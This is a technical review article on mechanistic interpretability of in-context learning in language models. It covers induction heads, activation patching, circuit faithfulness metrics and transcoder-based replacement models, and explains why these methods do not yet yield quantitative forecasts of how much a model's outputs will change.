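# From circuits to numbers: why mechanistic accounts of in-context learning do not yet forecast how much a model's behavior will change

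## Circuits, in-context learning and the numbers a forecast must give

In-context learning is a change in a language model's behavior that comes from examples or other material in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A user writes out a few worked cases, adds one without an answer, and the model continues the pattern. Since at least 2021, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have tried to work out which parts of a model do this. Here is a small instance:

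```
The train was late and filthy -> bar
We danced until the band went home -> foo
My new phone broke within a week -> bar
Grandma's birthday was a delight -> foo
The hotel lost our booking ->
```

The correct continuation is "bar". Ordinary text doesn't link that word to complaints, so the model has to get the connection from the four examples. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies prompts of this form in Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B, three openly available models with roughly three to four billion parameters each.

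Researchers can say a good deal about which parts of a model produce its answer. It is much harder to use that knowledge to predict how probable the answer "bar" will be if the prompt holds eight examples instead of four, though anyone can find out by running the model on the longer prompt. Extrapolating from the trend does not work well either. With one example per label, Gao and Gao's model gave the right label about 20% of the time (it can also give an answer that is not a label). With two per label it was right 60–80% of the time, and with six, 96%. Doubling the examples from one to two added at least 40 points, and tripling them from two to six added 16 to 36.

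### From tokens to a probability

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and then add further vectors to it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. Every layer takes its input from the streams and adds its output back to them, so layers can pass information to each other only through the streams.

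Attention heads move information between positions. A head does two separate calculations. To settle where it attends, it computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one, and scores each pair by their dot product. A function named softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, which gives weights that add up to one. To settle what it copies, the head multiplies the stream at each position by a fixed matrix and adds up the results according to the weights:

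output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ W_OV), where aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, q and k are the query and key vectors, and d is their length. Elhage and colleagues call the "where" part the query-key (QK) circuit and the "what" part the output-value (OV) circuit. At the last arrow of the hotel prompt, a head might put most of its weight on the two "bar" tokens and copy from them a vector that favors "bar". Gao and Gao separated the two parts by experiment. Exchanging the labels throughout a prompt affected the answer by changing what the heads copied, while replacing one example's sentence with one of the opposite class, with the labels unchanged, affected it by changing where the heads attended.

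The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers and work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their toy models, partly because they had had much less success understanding them, but the models people use all have MLP layers.

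After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream at the final position with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, a raw score. Since the stream is a sum, so is the logit, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

logit(bar) = embedding · u + Σ (head output · u) + Σ (MLP output · u)

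where u is the vector for "bar". Each term is a component's direct effect: what it adds to the score straight through the residual stream, leaving aside its influence on later components. The formula omits one step. Before the final dot product the model rescales the stream by a measure of the stream's own size, so every term depends a little on all the others.

A second softmax, over the whole vocabulary, turns logits into probabilities. Experimenters mostly track a simpler quantity, the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the alternative. The softmax total cancels in the subtraction, so for one-token labels the margin equals logit(bar) minus logit(foo). It is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Adding one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and adding two multiplies them by about 7.4. On one set of twelve-example prompts, Gao and Gao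 measured an average margin of 0.68 nats in Qwen3-4B, or odds of roughly two to one. The margin alone does not determine the probability of "bar", which also depends on the logits of all the other tokens.

Gao and Gao added up the direct effects of every head and MLP layer, and on average their sums came within 0.05 nats of the model's own margin. But they could do this only for prompts the model had already processed, so the sums were not forecasts. On a prompt with twice as many examples, each head has different inputs and writes a different vector, and the formula can't be used to predict that vector.

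### Circuits, and how researchers find them

A feature is a direction in the space of activations (the vectors inside the model) that researchers take to represent one concept. The term can also mean a learned unit that detects such a direction. In the hotel prompt, a feature is some direction along which the stream at a label token differs depending on whether a complaint or a happy sentence came before it. Models seem to store more features than the stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. This makes the directions overlap, so each one is harder to measure.

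In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that contributes to some behavior. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges represent the flow of information between them. Gao and Gao's circuit for label prompts works roughly as follows. Heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence into the label token after it. At the final arrow, heads in the upper layers attend to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy those labels forward.

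Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits that should reproduce a capability across a whole dataset from circuits that explain the answer to one particular query. The difference matters for forecasting because a graph traced on a single five-line prompt may not describe how the model processes a nine-line one. They also warn that an analysis can find a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behavior. Such an omission does little harm to a diagram, but it introduces an error of unknown size into a forecast that sums the pathways' effects.

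The evidence for circuits comes mainly from interventions. In an ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or a value from another prompt, and observes what changes. For example, one could replace one head's output at the last arrow with its average over many label prompts and see how far the margin for "bar" falls. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

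Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter changes the last line of the prompt, for example to "The hotel gave us a free upgrade", runs the model on this new version and saves one head's output. The experimenter then runs the model on the original prompt, replacing that head's output with the saved one. If "foo" becomes more likely relative to "bar", the head was carrying information about the class of the last sentence. When Gao and Gao changed the final sentence in this way, the margin in Qwen3-4B moved by 1.33 nats toward the other label. Patching the outputs of only two heads moved it by 0.53 nats, or 40% of the full change.

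Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions of patching test different things. Pasting activations from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the behavior, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If the answer needs both head A and head B, corrupting either one breaks the answer, so the first test finds both. Restoring either one alone fixes nothing, so the second test finds neither. If either head is enough on its own, the second test finds both, and the first finds neither when heads are corrupted one at a time.

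The choice of twin also limits what an experiment can find. Changing the last sentence reveals heads that respond to its class but misses heads that would do the same thing whatever the last sentence was. More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching results apply only to the distribution of prompts in the experiment. Effects measured on four-example prompts therefore need a separate test before we can assume they hold for eight-example prompts.

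### Induction heads

The first circuit that researchers proposed for in-context learning was the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. The circuit uses two heads in different layers. The first copies some information about each token into the next position. The second, the induction head proper, can then attend to positions where the preceding token matches the current one. If the text has contained A followed by B and now reaches A again, the second head attends to B and copies it, which makes B more likely as the next token. A one-layer model cannot do this because the second head depends on the first head's output.

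Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Exact matching does little for the hotel prompt, because the current token is the arrow and both "foo" and "bar" have followed arrows. The prompt needs a looser match, on the kind of sentence that came before the arrow. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in larger models do match loosely, and they showed a suggestive case using lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the digit encodes the combination of categories. One head in a 40-layer model put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type, and the same head also copied random sequences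 verbatim.

Their larger hypothesis was that induction heads carry out most in-context learning in models of every size. They measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss (the negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next) is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Across 34 models, this quantity rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same window in every model with more than one layer. When they changed the architecture so that one-layer models could form induction heads, those models improved too. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads removed almost all of the in-context learning. They had no ablations for their full-scale models and rated the evidence there as correlational.

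This account successfully explained the direction of the change, including the mistakes. Repetition makes the models more likely to copy, whether or not copying is right. After the abrupt change, they got better at completing "Dursley" on its later appearances in the opening of *Harry Potter*, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

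The account did not predict the size of the effect. The 0.4 nats, a factor of about 1.5 in the typical probability of the right token, was measured for the whole model on average text, not derived from the heads. More than 75% of the final in-context learning appears in the window when induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues remark that one might naively take this as the heads' share, but they give reasons against doing so, among them that other mechanisms may form at the same moment. They say outright that their argument from the mechanism itself leaves open what fraction of in-context learning the heads perform. That argument also gives no figure for how much a third complaint in a case like the hotel prompt adds to the odds of "bar" after the first two.

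### Four strengths of claim

Statements about circuits differ in how much they commit to, and it is easy to slide from a weaker one to a stronger one.

The weakest claim is only that a component matters. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clear example. With all induction heads set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic token sequences at chance level, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model also got much worse but stayed above chance, so something besides the induction heads contributed to its predictions.

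A stronger claim gives the direction of a component's effect, which matters because important components can work against the right answer. Gao and Gao found 24 heads in Qwen3-4B that write against whichever label came last. Ablating them together raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads. Ranking heads only by the size of their effect would place these 24 beside the heads that produce the answer.

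Other claims compare how much different components matter. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, concluded that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads. These are distinct from induction heads and carry a compact description of the task to the point where the model must answer. This conclusion revised the 2022 picture, though the ranking depends on the measure. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), ablating function-vector heads damaged few-shot scores on 19 tasks more than ablating induction heads did, but the order was reversed for the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Both results held in all three models tested. People had been using "in-context learning" to refer to both quantities.

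The strongest kind of claim predicts how much a given change to the prompt or the model will move a given output. An ablation result in nats measures what happened on the prompts in the experiment, whereas a forecast has to be made before the run. Gao and Gao tried this on a small scale. From the direct effects they had measured, they predicted that removing seven particular heads would cut the 0.68-nat margin by 0.3 to 0.5. The margin fell by 0.16, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. The change was in the predicted direction but too small, and they counted the result as weak support. They had already mapped this model in unusual detail, and the prompts were of a familiar kind.

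The following sections describe what it takes to get from the first three kinds of claim to a stated amount. A forecaster has to choose a quantity and a way of scoring the forecast, then describe the computation in parts, usually with an interpretable stand-in that leaves some of it out. The forecaster then takes measurements, which is difficult because overlapping features, compensating components and tasks spread over many heads all distort them. The last steps are to add up the effects, convert the sum into probabilities and check the result on new prompts. Later sections cover the most complete attempt so far, then alternatives such as fitting a curve to the model's behavior, estimating from the weights and training models that are easier to take apart, and finally which safety decisions need such a number.

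## Choosing what to forecast and how to score it

Before analyzing a circuit, a forecaster must decide which quantity to predict, for what change and range of prompts, how much error to accept, and which simpler forecast to beat.

The choice of quantity matters because different measures of the same behavior can move separately. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 such sentences, the right name had an average margin of 3.56 nats over the wrong one and an average probability of 49%. Accuracy, the share of sentences in which the model ranked the right name above the wrong one, was 99.3%. Adding a sentence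 that mentioned John once more raised the margin by only 0.09 nats but raised the probability of the right name by ten points, to 59%. Accuracy hardly changed, since it had almost no room to rise.

A rate over many prompts also depends on how the margins are distributed. If every prompt has a margin of 1 nat, the right answer is always more probable than the wrong one. If half the prompts have a margin of 5 nats and the other half have a margin of −3 nats, the average is still 1, but the wrong answer is more probable half the time.

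The easiest change to forecast is an ablation on prompts like those already measured. A new kind of prompt is harder. Wang and colleagues found a circuit that identifies "Mary" partly by detecting that "John" occurs twice, so they constructed passages in which both names occur twice. The margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23 nats, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. The direction of this change could be inferred from the circuit, but its size could not. Some heads also attended to the repeated "Mary", which the original analysis had not covered. Adding examples to an in-context prompt is a similar change. One can also try to use one model to forecast another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests how well signals from open models predict which sentences of a passage matter to other models' answers.

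In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish an explanation's accuracy, which is how well it fits the data available when it was constructed, from its fruitfulness, which is how well it does on data that were not available then. They also value precision, because a precise explanation rules out more outcomes. A forecast that gives a range, such as "the margin will fall by 0.3 to 0.5 nats", rules out most of the falls that "the margin will fall" allows.

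A circuit that recovers most of a model's performance on one version of a task can recover much less on a similar version. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) varied the syntax, complexity or domain of four standard tasks. Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and then asks what a particular box contains. A circuit found in Qwen2.5-7B on questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

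The acceptable error depends on the model's starting probability. A shift of half a nat raises the probability of one of two answers from 50% to 62%, but raises a 99% probability by less than half a percentage point. The simplest baseline is a forecast of no change, which can be hard to beat. When Gao and Gao forecast the effect of removing seven heads, the midpoint of their range missed by 0.24 nats, while a forecast of zero would have missed by 0.16.

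### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers usually score a circuit by how much of the model's behavior it reproduces. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. Let F be the average margin on the task, M the full model, and C the circuit. The experimenter runs C by ablating everything outside it.

A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). Their circuit of 26 attention heads fell 0.46 nats short of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87%. To compare tasks with different scales, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, normalize the score:

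faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's score, b is the model's score on the normal prompts, and b′ is its score on corrupted ones, which call for a different answer. They looked for circuits that recover at least 85% with 1–2% of the model's connections. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the result also depends on how the experimenter ablates the rest of the model.

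A faithful circuit can still omit half of the mechanism. If two separate groups of heads can each produce the answer, either group alone is faithful. Completeness guards against this by requiring circuit and model to stay similar when both lose the same components:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every subset K of C

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences between the circuit and the model, but a greedy search found subsets for which the difference reached 3.09 nats, or 87% of the original margin. Completeness was the test that this circuit failed, and it is the one closest to what a forecaster needs because it measures whether the circuit responds to an ablation by the same amount as the model.

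Minimality requires every component to matter in some situation. For each head v, there should be a subset K such that removing v along with K changes the circuit's margin substantially compared with removing K alone. Removing each of the 26 heads in this way changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value.

Even a high faithfulness score does not mean there is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using a mix of arithmetic and box prompts. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit found using only arithmetic prompts scored −0.17 on boxes. All these scores, like Gao and Gao's sums of direct effects, require running the model on the prompts in question, so they are not forecasts.

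### Errors that cancel

An average can hide large errors on single prompts. Here is an invented example with margins in nats:

| Prompt | Model | Circuit | Error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 6.8 | +2.8 |
| D | 3.0 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 2.7 | −0.3 |

The circuit recovers 90% of the average margin. On prompt D, however, it gives the wrong answer a higher probability, while the model gives the right one odds of 20 to 1. The circuit's average absolute error is 2.45 nats. Guessing 3.0 nats for every prompt, without using the circuit at all, would give an average absolute error of 0.5 nats.

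The IOI circuit has a similar problem. Miller and colleagues found that the percentage of the margin the circuit recovered varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50% and outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extremes are largely benign because the score divides by the model's change in output, so a small gap produces a huge percentage on prompts where that change is tiny.

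This is a good reason to score forecasts in nats rather than percentages, but large errors remain even without the division that percentages require. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Over a million pairs of normal and corrupted IOI prompts, the divergence between model and circuit averaged 5.15, exceeded 9.25 for one pair in a hundred, and reached a maximum of 14.64. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. The study paired prompts more freely than earlier studies had, which may make the test harsher. Under the same procedure, a circuit for the greater-than task, in which the model completes the end year of an event, had a lower divergence, with a mean of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31.

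Cancellation can also let a false hypothesis pass a test. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis about what each part of a network computes. It replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this makes no difference. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should not change. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* applies the method to small synthetic programs with known workings. The method often worked well. Among 24 hypotheses about the order in which a program added four digits, those with more mistakes got worse losses.

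Causal scrubbing failed on a program that adds up a list and then wrongly adds 2. The last number in the list is always +1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the program ignores it. To test this, causal scrubbing replaces that number at random. Half the time the replacement is the same number, so the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time −1 replaces +1 and the error drops to 0, and in the remaining quarter +1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

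*Practical Pitfalls* recommends looking at individual samples, which would have exposed the problem. Squaring the errors would also have exposed it, because their mean square rises from 4 to 6. This kind of cancellation is more likely when the model itself performs badly, as language models often do with only one or two examples in the prompt.

### How stable the circuits are

A forecast is also less certain if we are unsure which components belong in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues introduced a widely used search method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It scores each connection between components, or edge, by using gradients to estimate how much the output would change if that edge carried its activation from a corrupted prompt. The high-scoring edges make up the circuit.

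Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, using IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement tasks. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement (a bootstrap) and searched for a circuit each time. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It averaged 0.56, where 1 would mean identical circuits. On average, the circuits gave a different answer from the model on 44% of prompts.

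Changing the method's settings could alter the circuit almost completely. In the instruction-tuned Llama, overlap with the median circuit was 0.086 for one configuration on greater-than and 0.071 for another on IOI. Yet six of the seven configurations had error rates of 19% or 20% on greater-than.

Part of the instability comes from the effects themselves, which vary from prompt to prompt. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated each edge's effect exactly on every prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. It often exceeded the mean when the effects were estimated from gradients with plain EAP, the simpler method that EAP-IG extends.

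Circuits with different edges can still produce similar behavior. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the prompts' tokens were and used ACDC, a search method that removes edges one at a time. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three extractions from the same token-frequency range. But when circuits were tested on data from another extraction, their average accuracy was 99.0–101.7% of that on their own data, depending on the model.

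They also found that accuracy depends on the level of evaluation. A strict test keeps only the selected edges, while a looser one keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. For the edges common to all conditions, the looser test raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. The strict score is therefore the appropriate one to report with a sum over the selected edges, because the looser score includes the effects of edges missing from that sum.

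Results also vary with wording. Wu and colleagues reduced the effect of resampling with a new scoring method, but found that different sentence templates for the same task can activate circuits with almost no overlap.

These results affect how wide a forecast's error bars should be. Suppose an edge's effect has a standard deviation of half its mean. Measuring the effect on 100 prompts gives the mean to within about 5%, which is useful for forecasting an average over similar prompts. For a single new prompt, the typical error is still about 50%. Summing the effects of ten equal edges reduces this error to about 16% if they vary independently, but not at all if they rise and fall together.

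This calculation takes the circuit as given. To include uncertainty about the circuit, a forecaster has to repeat the whole procedure, including the search, with resampled prompts and other reasonable settings, and report how much the final forecasts vary. Edge overlap can't measure this variation, since very different circuits may give similar forecasts. For bad cases, the forecaster can use uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's sample-size calculation, which shows that the largest of 59 independent errors has a 95% chance of being at or above the true 95th percentile.

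### Why correlation says nothing about size

Researchers often validate predicted effects by correlating them with measured ones, but correlation doesn't show whether the predictions are the right size. Spearman's rank correlation depends only on their order. Suppose three ablations change the margin by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 nats, and the forecasts were 1, 2 and 4. The rank correlation is 1, although every forecast is ten times too large. Pearson's correlation is also 1, because it measures the fit to a straight line of any positive slope, and so r² is 1 too. *Surrogate Fidelity* reports r² and Spearman correlations, which are suitable for testing whether one model's signals track another's but could not validate a forecast in nats. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' guarantee for their scoring method concerns the order of effects.

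Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, followed the probability of the correct token through the layers, both in the full circuit and in the part common to all conditions. The two curves correlated at 0.99–1.00 in all five models, but the common part's final probability ranged from 0.72 to 1.07 times the full circuit's. Pooling models can also mislead. The share of common edges and circuit size had a correlation of 0.96 across all five models, but an average correlation of 0.01 within individual models.

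### A checklist for quantitative predictions

- Did the researchers state the quantity, its unit and an interval before running the model on the test prompts?
- How do the test prompts differ from those used to find and measure the circuit?
- How large are the errors on single prompts, ignoring signs, and how large are the worst 5%?
- Does the forecast beat "no change" and a constant guess?
- When one plots measured changes against forecast changes, is the slope close to one and the intercept close to zero?
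- Does the interval allow for resampled prompts, other settings and a repeated search?
- Did the evaluation keep only the components and edges that went into the forecast?

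## Replacement models and the part of the computation they leave out

The circuits described so far mostly treat a whole attention head or MLP layer as one node. An MLP layer has thousands of neurons, so an arrow into "MLP layer 12" doesn't show what the layer computes, or what it would add to the stream if the prompt held four more examples. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller units, often by training a second network that imitates the MLP layers with units that are easier to interpret, putting it in their place, and studying the resulting copy. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and measured how far the copies could be trusted.

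### From a transcoder to a replacement model

A transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP layer and tries to predict the vector that comes out. It does this with a very large set of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ:

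a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream, E(ℓ) is a learned encoder matrix, and a(ℓ) holds the activations of the features that take their input at layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The decoder matrices D turn the active features back into a vector, ŷ(ℓ), which should resemble the layer's real output y(ℓ).

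To train the transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues ran the original model on billions of tokens of text and saved the streams and MLP outputs. An optimizer then adjusted E and D to make this sum small:

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first term is the squared error over all layers. The second is a penalty on active features, where dᵢ is everything feature i writes, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is only slightly larger for a strongly active feature than for a moderately active one, so it mostly limits how many features are active. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

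The replacement model is the original with every MLP output swapped for ŷ. Attention works as before. The transcoder was trained on streams from the original model, but in the replacement model it receives streams that already contain its own errors from earlier layers, so the errors can compound. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used ordinary text and included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which probably lowered the score by leaving out the easy ones. For a forecaster, though, matching the top token is a lenient criterion. If the original gives "bar" a probability of 75% and the replacement gives it 35%, the two still match as long as the replacement gives every other token less than 35%.

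### Making the copy exact on one prompt

To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate local replacement model for each prompt they study. Barez and colleagues describe the construction, which amounts to three steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention weights, its MLP outputs and the numbers by which it rescales the stream.
2. Run the transcoder in place of the MLP layers, with the saved attention weights and rescaling numbers held fixed.
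3. At each layer and token position, subtract the transcoder's output from the real MLP output and add the difference back as a constant error term.

With the error terms added, every activation and logit in the replacement model equals the original's. This is true by construction, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder approximates the MLP well. Even a transcoder that always output zero would give an exact match, because the error terms would then contain the entire MLP output.

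The exactness doesn't carry over to another prompt because the error terms depend on the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one MLP layer adds 0.50 nats to the margin for "bar" on a four-example prompt, with 0.40 from the transcoder and 0.10 from the error term. On an eight-example prompt, the real layer adds 0.90 and the transcoder 0.60. With the old error term, the replacement model gives 0.70, which is 0.20 too low. The forecaster could find the correct error term by running the original model on the longer prompt, but that run would already show the behavior being forecast. The longer prompt also has extra token positions, which have no saved error terms or attention weights.

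Holding attention and rescaling fixed makes the path from one feature to the next linear, so each feature's effect on a later one is its activation times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of such effects. Ameisen and colleagues draw these effects as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so a path traced backward from the answer stops when it reaches one.

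The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of stopping at error nodes. On "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61. The same graph scored 0.80 on a second measure, completeness, which gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs come mostly from features. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open-source library for training these transcoders, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

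For some prompts, error nodes dominate. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Earlier circuits made of learned features had the same weakness. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the circuits interpreted in one such study had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and that removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

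An attribution graph also shows only the features that are active on its own prompt. A feature just below its threshold doesn't appear, even though one more example might activate it. The direct weights between features are the same for every prompt, so they would be a natural starting point for a forecast, but many of the largest reflect interference rather than real connections.

### The size of an effect is less reliable than its direction

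In one test of the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effects on other features. These effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence scores from the graphs. This supports using the graphs to rank connections, but the scores cannot predict how large an effect will be. Computing them means taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling the edges entering each node to add up to one, which discards the signs and units.

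A second test, which bears directly on the size of the response, applied the same small change at one token position in the original 18-layer model and in its local replacement, then compared how the two residual streams responded. One layer later, the two responses had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 and an average normalized squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity compares only directions and equals 1 when they are the same. Normalized squared error is the squared distance between the two responses divided by the squared length of the original model's response, so a replacement that did not respond at all would score 1. Two responses of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The averages are therefore consistent with a response of about the right size and a somewhat wrong direction.

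The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The predicted direction of the response gradually became less accurate, and the researchers describe the effect on its magnitude as potentially "catastrophically detrimental". Transcoders with more features had lower reconstruction errors, but they predicted the magnitude of the response less accurately.

This is the most important result in *Circuit Tracing* for forecasting. Suppose the copy's response has a cosine of 0.8 with the real one but is three times as long. Its normalized squared error is 9 + 1 − 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 5.2, compared with 1 for predicting no change. The copy could still correctly predict whether "bar" would become more or less likely. But the difference of the two label vectors converts the final response into a change in margin, so tripling the response triples that change, and a real effect of 0.3 nats could be predicted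 as roughly 0.9.

The researchers suspect that frozen normalization is one reason. When a change makes the residual stream larger, the original model divides by a larger number, which dampens the change, but the local replacement still divides by the old number. They didn't report testing this explanation. They also froze the attention weights in the original model during the comparison, so the errors they measured exclude any from attention.

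Their case studies look more successful than these measurements, partly because they test less. The researchers usually changed a group of related features together, tried several layer ranges, kept the one with the largest effect, and checked whether the result went in the expected direction. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In a prompt with an acronym to complete, inhibiting one small group at a strength of −1 barely changed the answer, but inhibiting it at −5 had a clear effect. Choosing a multiplier that produces a visible effect can confirm the effect's direction, but it gives little information about how large the effect is in the unmodified model.

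Even a strikingly successful intervention may not support a numerical rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Suppressing the features for a final digit of 6 changed the answer to 98, which has the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final digit of 9 should give 92, with the final digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

Published circuit studies can also omit the numbers needed to compare effect sizes. A companion paper to *Circuit Tracing* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reproduced the shape of one of that paper's intervention curves on open models but could not find the planned-word features behind it. The companion paper did not report its intervention strengths or the baseline probabilities.

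### Frozen attention and in-context learning

Freezing attention makes in-context learning especially hard to explain, because much of the computation consists of finding the right place in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". An induction head can supply "Sally", the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrows run from the earlier "Sally" to a feature that promotes saying "Sally", and to the answer itself. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that position, because it takes the saved attention weights as given. Earlier methods could explain that step, and the researchers say that this case might count as a regression.

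The same gap appeared in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to tokens after "(B)" but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

Gao and Gao's label prompts would have the same problem. Replacing one example's sentence changes the answer by changing where heads attend. A local replacement model built on the old prompt would keep the old attention weights, so it would miss that whole effect.

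Adding examples causes a more basic problem. Suppose an attention head at the last arrow gives each of the two "bar" tokens a weight of 0.3. A prompt with eight examples has four "bar" tokens, which can't all get a weight of 0.3 because the head's weights must add up to 1. To predict the new weights, we need to know how the queries and keys respond to the extra examples, which the method leaves out.

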